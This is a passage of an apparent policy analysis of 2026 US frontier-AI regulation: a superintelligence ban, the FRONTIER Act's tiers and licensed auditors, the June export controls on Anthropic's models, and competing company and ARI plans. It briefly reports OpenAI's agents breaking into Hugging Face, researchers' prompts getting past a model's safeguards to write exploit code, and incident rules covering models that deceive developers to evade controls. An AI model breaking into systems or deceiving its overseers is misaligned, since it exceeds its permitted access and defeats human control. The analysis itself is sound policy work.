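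The force of the objection depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If so, a country that banned it would risk giving a rival a decisive advantage. Otherwise, a country would gain nothing by building one first. Sanders and Casar clearly fear the second case, while Trump, judging by his remark, assumes the first. Even if the sponsors are right, a domestic ban is not enough, because an uncontrollable system built in China would endanger Americans too. The ban could still delay such a system. Trump also said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and if so, a pause would stop the developers closest to building one. The American lead would shrink during the pause, for which the bill sets no end date.

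Some advocates are therefore pursuing international agreements and foreign laws directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that countries halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Its authors work at MIRI, which advised Romney's office on his framework. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in several countries on national bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

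An international ban would need rules that one country can check in another. Inspectors could count the chips in a foreign data center and estimate how much training it can do. They would have far more trouble determining whether a secret model deceives people or speeds up research. ControlAI's compute thresholds would therefore be easier to put into a treaty than the traits in the Sanders-Casar bill.

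## The FRONTIER Act's tiers of developers and licensed auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, two months before Sanders and Casar introduced their ban. The bill is much milder than the ban. It sorts developers into tiers by size and would require licenses only for the private auditors who check the largest developers.

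### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. Much of the draft dealt with other matters, such as job losses, cybersecurity and research funding. Its rules for frontier models closely followed state laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

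Unlike those state laws, the draft provides for licensed auditors, which the sponsors call independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an IVO to check whether the developer followed its own published safety framework and whether that framework was good enough. CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, would license the IVOs.

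The draft would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws specifically about AI model development. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the July bill. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

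The sponsors made both changes within seven weeks. The July bill preempts state law on fewer subjects and lets the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop building, releasing or using a model. It also divides the big developers into two classes, requires an IVO only for the upper one, and makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had described the draft as "net-negative as written", called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The later comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

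### Three classes of developer

The classes are cumulative, so a developer in a higher class also has the duties of those below. In the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they are:

| Class | Who is in it | What the class adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | A public transparency report on each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents |
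| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework; a yearly outside audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed IVO |

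The dollar figures are totals for a company and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, each with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over three years, one company earned $300 million and spent $2 billion, so it is a large developer. The other earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion, so it must also retain an IVO.

The compute count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. A developer therefore could not stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages, as it arguably could under Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill or the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft.

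A transparency report covers the model's intended uses, restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer may publish it on the day of release. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. Developers must report stolen or altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

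A large developer's framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, protects model weights, and decides whether to release models or use them internally. The company must follow its framework, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce this. If a framework ruled out releasing any model that could guide a novice in making a bioweapon, a court might block such a release. But the company writes its own framework and can weaken it if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and these would largely determine how much protection the class provides.

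Under the FRONTIER Act's registration rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary has no power to reject or suspend it. Hadfield's proposed registry was stricter on both points. A company that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, a small sum for a business that has spent $1 billion on AI.

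### How an auditor gets and loses its license

To become an IVO, an organization must submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan must describe how the organization would measure a developer's safety practices, recommend corrections, check that the developer made them, and keep its own methods up to date. It must also list the organization's subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise on these decisions.

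The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if:

- the plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a change compromised its independence;
- new technology made its methods obsolete;
- it broke its other duties under the law;
- models it had verified lacked acceptable protection against catastrophic risk.

The last ground for losing a license does not apply if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the failure occurred because the developer did not implement the fix. This gives IVOs a strong reason to document the problems they find and the fixes they recommend.

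The bill gives licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. The immunity may be necessary to attract auditors, since one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them, but it leaves loss of the license as the main penalty for careless work.

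### What the auditor has to judge

An IVO assesses a developer's whole safety system, including its internal use of models, rather than approving models one by one. The developer must give the IVO timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress a bad result or negotiate changes before officials see it. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days.

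The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The IVO must therefore look for loss of control. The Romney bill did not let officials require developers to test for it.

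The bill also avoids a problem with the Romney bill's baseline, which would have risen as small AI models improved. A developer is not responsible for information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of any size). The developer therefore could not excuse its model's bioweapon advice by pointing to a weaker chatbot that gives the same advice.

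The standard for passing is more troubling. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, which is an expected loss of 100 lives. If its medical uses are likely to save 500 lives, it could pass, although many people would consider the risk far too high. The more useful a model is, the more dangerous it could be and still pass. The IVO's security engineers would also have to forecast how much good a model will do, which is outside their expertise.

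### A bad report does not stop a release

The Under Secretary can refuse to license an auditor, but developers do not need any official's permission to train or release a model. A developer can therefore release its model unless someone acts to stop it.

If an IVO reports on March 1 that a company's safeguards against bioweapons are inadequate, the company has until March 15 to describe what it has done or plans to do about them. The IVO then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate, and by March 31 the company must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. The company can release its model at any time during that month, and even after the IVO has rejected the response.

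The company would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its reports, but the bill does not clearly require the company to make the recommended fixes. The Under Secretary might be able to require them by regulation, because the bill calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". However, that phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, so a developer could argue that it does not apply to developers.

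If an IVO finds that a model lacks acceptable safeguards in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may issue an emergency order but does not have to.

### The emergency order

The Secretary can order any frontier developer to stop, including one in the lowest class, without a referral from an IVO. An order may cover training and internal use as well as release, and it can be limited to certain customers, uses or means of access. For example, the Secretary could forbid a company from publishing a model's weights but let it keep offering the model on its own servers, an option that the Romney bill did not expressly include.

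The threshold for using the emergency power is lower than "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might read the phrase more narrowly because Congress called this an emergency power.

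An order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary finds that there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
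3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before it expires, with a written finding that explains the facts and reasons.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the order's stated conditions or the imminent risk has passed. Congress must receive a copy within three days of the order. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years, the same maximum as in the Romney bill.

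Until there is a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. After that, a developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would remain in force during the lawsuit unless the court decided otherwise. A Secretary who let a provisional order expire would therefore never have to defend its factual basis in court. The bill limits this tactic by forbidding a second provisional order unless the circumstances are materially different, but a 45-day halt could still seriously harm a company.

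An emergency order also comes too late for published weights, because it binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly work with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the model. An IVO would probably know about a very large developer's plans in advance, but officials might first hear of a smaller developer's open-weight model from the transparency report on the day of release. The Romney bill at least required developers to send test results to the government before release.

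The sponsors also used the emergency power to limit the executive branch, which had restricted particular models in June 2026. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. An administration could still try to cite another justification, but a developer could ask the court to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

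### Regulatory markets

King traces the IVO system to "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed for AI in April 2023. The government would choose the results it wanted, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve them. Lawmakers would not need to write technical standards that could soon be outdated, and the regulators could hire people whom the government might struggle to recruit.

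The FRONTIER Act follows this plan in part. The government sets a general goal, each IVO proposes its own tests, and developers choose among the licensed IVOs. But the IVOs mostly have an auditor's powers. They can recommend changes and alert officials but cannot order a developer to do anything.

Competition among auditors is supposed to improve quality. King argues that developers will avoid auditors known to be slow or incompetent, and that the Commerce Department can revoke the licenses of those that do biased or shoddy work. The first point is weak because developers also have reason to avoid a thorough auditor that finds expensive problems. If auditors compete on speed and price, the most lenient may win the most business.

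Because there are so few very large developers, one client might provide most of the income of an independent verification organization (IVO), creating the rubber-stamp problem that Guha and colleagues warned about. To address this, the bill would require reports to go directly to the government, punish IVOs whose verified models prove unsafe, and require rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

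These are useful safeguards, but officials may not find out that an audit was lenient until a model has caused harm. The bill also expressly forbids large developers from making the annual compliance auditor's pay depend on the result, but oddly leaves the rules for IVOs, whose judgments matter more, to the Under Secretary. Congress could go further and have the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a common fund. That would reduce the competition that supporters value, but IVOs could still compete for assignments.

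### Company size as a stand-in for danger

Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Sorting developers by size is practical because accountants can measure revenue and spending more reliably than anyone can measure a model's danger, and because a company that has spent $10 billion can afford an IVO.

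A company's size is a poor guide to what its model can do. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue, and so avoid the top class. With less than $50 million in revenue, it would fall into the lowest class, which has no duty to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. He suggests that either high revenue or high spending should be enough to put a company in the top class. That would solve the problem, but it could require a bank or retailer with large revenues to retain an IVO if it trained a single frontier model. A test based on spending alone would be simpler.

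The compute threshold has a similar flaw because the Under Secretary can raise it but not lower it. The bill instructs her to set thresholds that cover the models and developers posing catastrophic risk, yet she could not cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft had the opposite imbalance. King would let the Under Secretary move the threshold in both directions and add benchmarks that could identify dangerous models regardless of their compute.

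Danger matters once a developer is in one of the upper two classes, because the developer must set risk thresholds in its framework and specify how it will test models against them. But the company sets the most important thresholds itself, subject to the government's minimum requirements and, for the largest developers, an IVO's criticism. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked that the government set binding safety standards itself. Whether the FRONTIER Act would satisfy them depends on how demanding the Under Secretary made the minimum requirements.

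### What states could no longer do

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. States could still pass laws on how people and businesses use AI, on protecting children and on their own purchases of AI. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the law.

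The word "new" might protect existing state laws, or it might cover any duty that goes beyond the federal ones. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill supports a broad reading, because it names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the sponsors have in mind.

King defends preemption as a way to spare companies duplicate or contradictory rules, and notes that the July bill's preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's. But the sponsors removed the three-year time limit, so the narrower preemption would be permanent. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project had complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Her objection still applies to the three areas.

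States would probably also lose the power to license frontier models. The bill's definition of outside auditing includes any requirement that a developer obtain "other approval as a condition of" releasing a model, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. The federal government would not require such approval either.

A more immediate problem is that preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. The duty to retain an IVO would begin no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. If she took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and then issued a license at once, the first IVO assessments would become compulsory about eighteen months after enactment. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked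 Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. This would add little burden for developers, since they already have to comply with the state laws in effect.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum, also criticizes the July bill for dropping the June draft's protection for AI company employees who report violations of federal AI law. An employee could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel and then lose their job. The missing protection could also weaken audits, because IVOs are outsiders and may depend on employees to tell them what is missing from the records.

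### Progress in Congress

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day Obernolte introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, had pressed for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had not become law as of early December 2026.

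No senator appears to have introduced a companion bill. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate proposal in September, and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill within a week. According to Stan, developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, which would give those experts a larger role than the FRONTIER Act does. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.

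## Government control of releases in 2026 and the plans to put it into law

In June 2026, a month before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, federal officials held back the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although no licensing statute was in place. The Commerce Department used its power over exports to stop Anthropic, while OpenAI held back at the White House's request. Both companies and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) have published plans for a statutory process.

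### The order of June 2

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave access only to selected organizations. Tech Policy Press reported that some administration officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", but the order President Trump signed on June 2 was milder. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

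The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a voluntary process:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
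4. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not limit how long a model can be available only to partners.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This means only that agencies cannot use that section as authority for such requirements. It does not bar the requirements themselves, although a White House official later said that the order does. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

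### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

On June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, with criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to a Bloomberg report in NewsTimes (2026). The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both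 models for everyone.

Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

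Anthropic thought this was a poor reason for a recall. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Lutnick's letter gave no technical details that outsiders could weigh against Anthropic's tests.

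The legal basis was new as well. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence users. But the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it had none. The military intelligence rule applies only to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. A June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the statute requires. A customer with employees in Canada also sued.

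The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but kept Fable 5 blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it presumably came back first because officials knew who would be using it. On June 30, 18 days after the controls began, he withdrew them for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

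In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He said in September, "They've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

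### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, but OpenAI never received an order to do so. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

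OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman had told employees there would be 20 partners and that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. It cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release.

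CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the limited preview began.

### The framework nobody outside could read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to write the details of the voluntary review. On August 4, White House staff showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The administration did not plan to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered.

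People briefed on the meetings told Axios some of what it contained:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria.
- During the 30-day review, developers keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.
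- The framework does not apply to open models, and officials should not read it as restricting models that developers have already released openly.

The framework's exemption for open releases is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall a model once it has been released openly. The exemption protects small developers and researchers who depend on open models, and it may also reflect the difficulty of controlling models that Chinese companies publish. But a pre-release review would work best for open releases, which the framework leaves out.

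The government has some reason to keep part of a security test secret, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to fail them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. These reasons don't explain why a company should not know who reviews its model or how long a decision can take. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A startup can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it cannot plan around the threshold while the threshold is secret.

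### Was this licensing?

In response to reports that OpenAI had received government permission for a release, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models, and that any tests or meetings were voluntary.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review was voluntary in name only, because officials had just forced Anthropic's models off the market and the next company had good reason to agree to whatever they asked. The Center, a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, also pointed to his record of retaliation and imagined an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee. It conceded that the action against Anthropic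 might have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. Spencer Fane, which advises companies on such risks and has no evident partisan motive, also concluded that directives backed by criminal penalties had made the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

The official's account formally fits OpenAI's case, since no law would have punished the company for launching on its original date. It does not fit Anthropic's case, because Lutnick's letter explicitly required a license, though the license was for foreign access and the ban on American users was a side effect.

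| Feature of a license | Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | Yes, backed by criminal penalties | No legal power; a request made two weeks after the action against Anthropic |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Tiers | None, though vetted partners regained access before the public | None, though vetted partners got access before the public |
| Deadline for a decision | None; the restrictions lasted 18 days | None; the limited preview lasted 13 days |
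| Appeal | None in the letters; a customer sued | None, since there was no formal decision |

The government thus had the defining power of a licensing authority but almost none of the usual procedures. The staged access resembles the tiered license in the 2024 Romney framework, except that officials negotiated the tier with each company instead of assigning it after an evaluation.

Both episodes ended within three weeks, faster than the 90-day review in the Romney bill. Informal control let the administration respond quickly to a new kind of risk while Congress had nothing ready. But the speed depended on the two companies being able to send executives and engineers to Washington at a few days' notice. A smaller developer might have waited longer, and it would have had no deadline to cite.

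### OpenAI's plan: a required test without a veto

OpenAI wants Congress to require evaluations by CAISI but give it no power to block releases. Like Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill, the proposal would make review compulsory without requiring a license, but CAISI would run the evaluations instead of the Energy Department. Had it been in force in June, it would have guaranteed the government an evaluation of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI could then have released the model to everyone regardless of the findings.

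The plan also calls for federal rules to replace state ones. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, hoped states such as California, New York and Illinois would pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt as the national standard (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

OpenAI would gain a good deal from this plan. It already works with CAISI, so a duty to do so would add little burden, and it would no longer have to fear an open-ended delay like the one in June. There is still a reasonable argument for the design. Testers who cannot stop a product have less reason to worry about lawsuits and political pressure, and may report more frankly. The plan is weakest when testers find something serious, because Congress would then have to rely on the developer's good sense, liability after the fact, or another agency using export controls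 again.

According to 高, Google favors a less demanding plan, in which an independent body, supported by industry and overseen by the federal government, would verify voluntary safety audits.

### Anthropic's plan: a power to ground a model

Of the three plans, Anthropic's comes closest to a license. It would have Congress require testing and independent evaluation, and let the government block or reverse a deployment, a power OpenAI would withhold. The framework is modeled on aviation safety, where a regulator certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly passengers in it and can ground the whole fleet if a fault appears later.

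On the day it had to suspend access to Fable 5, Anthropic repeated its support for a government power to block unsafe deployments. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said that the government should use a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the directive met none of these conditions. Anthropic later asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, which suggests a single class rather than tiers based on company size like those in the FRONTIER Act. Unlike OpenAI, it opposes overriding state safety laws unless the federal law is at least as strong.

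A power to reverse a deployment needs a standard for when to use it. After the June episode, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreaking method on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do than with tools that are already available?
- For how many kinds of attack does the method work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the method into a real attack?
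- How easily can other people find the method?

If the government had used this scale in June, the Amazon researchers' method would have scored low on the first question, assuming Anthropic's tests correctly showed that weaker models could do the same work. A method that let beginners attack power grids with a single prompt would score high on several questions. Officials could attach a response to each range of scores, from a routine repair to an immediate shutdown, so that developers would know in advance what could get a model recalled.

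Anthropic is open to the objection that it helped write a scale on which its own incident looks minor. The company also had a lot of money at stake. Weeks before the directive, it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Investors would much prefer a predictable process to a letter that arrives on a Friday evening. Yet Anthropic also asked for a stronger government power over its own products than either of its main rivals did. That is difficult to explain by commercial interest alone, unless the company expects to pass the tests more easily than its rivals would.

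### ARI's plan: minimum standards and government examiners

ARI published its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. The group campaigns for AI regulation and would gain influence if Congress adopted its ideas, but it has no model to release. The blueprint begins by criticizing existing state laws for making developers publish safety frameworks without requiring the frameworks to be any good.

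A developer would have duties if it met both of these conditions:

- it has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models.

The blueprint has only one class of covered developer. It has no revenue test, so it would cover a well-funded research company with no sales, which could escape the top class of the FRONTIER Act. The regulator could adjust the compute threshold and should eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. The rules would also apply to models that a company uses only internally.

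Each developer would publish a framework covering five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. For each risk, the framework would have to state the test results at which the developer will act and explain why its tests are sufficient. Duties would therefore rise with a model's capabilities, but the thresholds would be in each company's framework rather than in statutory tiers. The regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and raise them over time. It could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but only if this did not reduce the public's margin of safety. Critics found a stricter ratchet in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, and this one raises the same worry that rules will outlive their purpose.

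Government examiners would do all the checking at first, because ARI thinks that no healthy market of private auditors exists yet. One team would test the models. Another would keep watch on each developer's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. If enough good auditors emerged for a particular risk, the system would change in two stages:

1. The government and one accredited auditor, chosen by the developer, both examine the company.
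2. Two accredited auditors do so. The developer picks one and the government assigns the other.

Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from a single client. These rules address the risk of auditors rubber-stamping their clients' work more directly than the FRONTIER Act does, because an auditor could not count on keeping work by pleasing its client. Only the government could ever decide whether a framework was adequate. But the plan needs a large staff of skilled examiners from the start, and Guha and colleagues doubted in 2023 that the government could hire them.

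Senior officials could order a developer to halt training, internal use or release, or to recall a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the government would have had to go to court by June 15 to keep Lutnick's June 12 letter in force. Under the FRONTIER Act, by comparison, a developer could wait up to 45 days for a court to examine the facts behind an order.

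ARI wants each framework to state when the developer must stop. In its example, if anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should halt until the dispute is resolved. Read literally, this example would let an examiner delay a release just by disagreeing, without an emergency or a court's involvement, and with no deadline for resolving the dispute. That would give officials something close to a licensing power, and Congress would need to say who can raise a dispute and how long it can last. The result may be intentional, because ARI's earlier post *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* said that frontier models "must pass" an evaluation.

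| | OpenAI | Anthropic | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI | Independent evaluators, under a legal duty to test | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited auditors |
| Can the government stop a release? | Not because of the evaluation | Yes, and it can reverse one | Yes, by an emergency order that soon needs a court's approval |
| State laws | Federal rules replace them | They stay unless the federal law is as strong | A developer satisfies a state duty by meeting an equally protective federal one |

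### Closing the other route

A new statute would not by itself prevent another intervention like the one in June. If Congress passed OpenAI's plan and left export law alone, a Commerce Secretary who disliked CAISI's findings could still send a letter like Lutnick's. ARI wants its rules to replace ad hoc intervention, but the blueprint leaves the Commerce Department's export powers intact. The FRONTIER Act would address this by making its emergency procedure the only way for officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Center for American Progress would go further by requiring disclosure and court review of every federal restriction on a model, whatever law officials rely on, and perhaps by letting Congress override the restriction.

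## How the designs sort the same models

The easiest way to see how the proposals differ is to run the same models through each of them. Three invented cases bring out the main differences:

- Model A is a start-up's general-purpose model. It has 100 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion tokens on rented computers, which took 6 × 10^24 operations.
- Model B is a large company's general-purpose model. It uses one trillion parameters for each token and learned from 40 trillion tokens in the company's own data center, which took 2.4 × 10^26 operations. Customers reach it through the company's servers.
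- Model C is Model B after the company publishes the weights.

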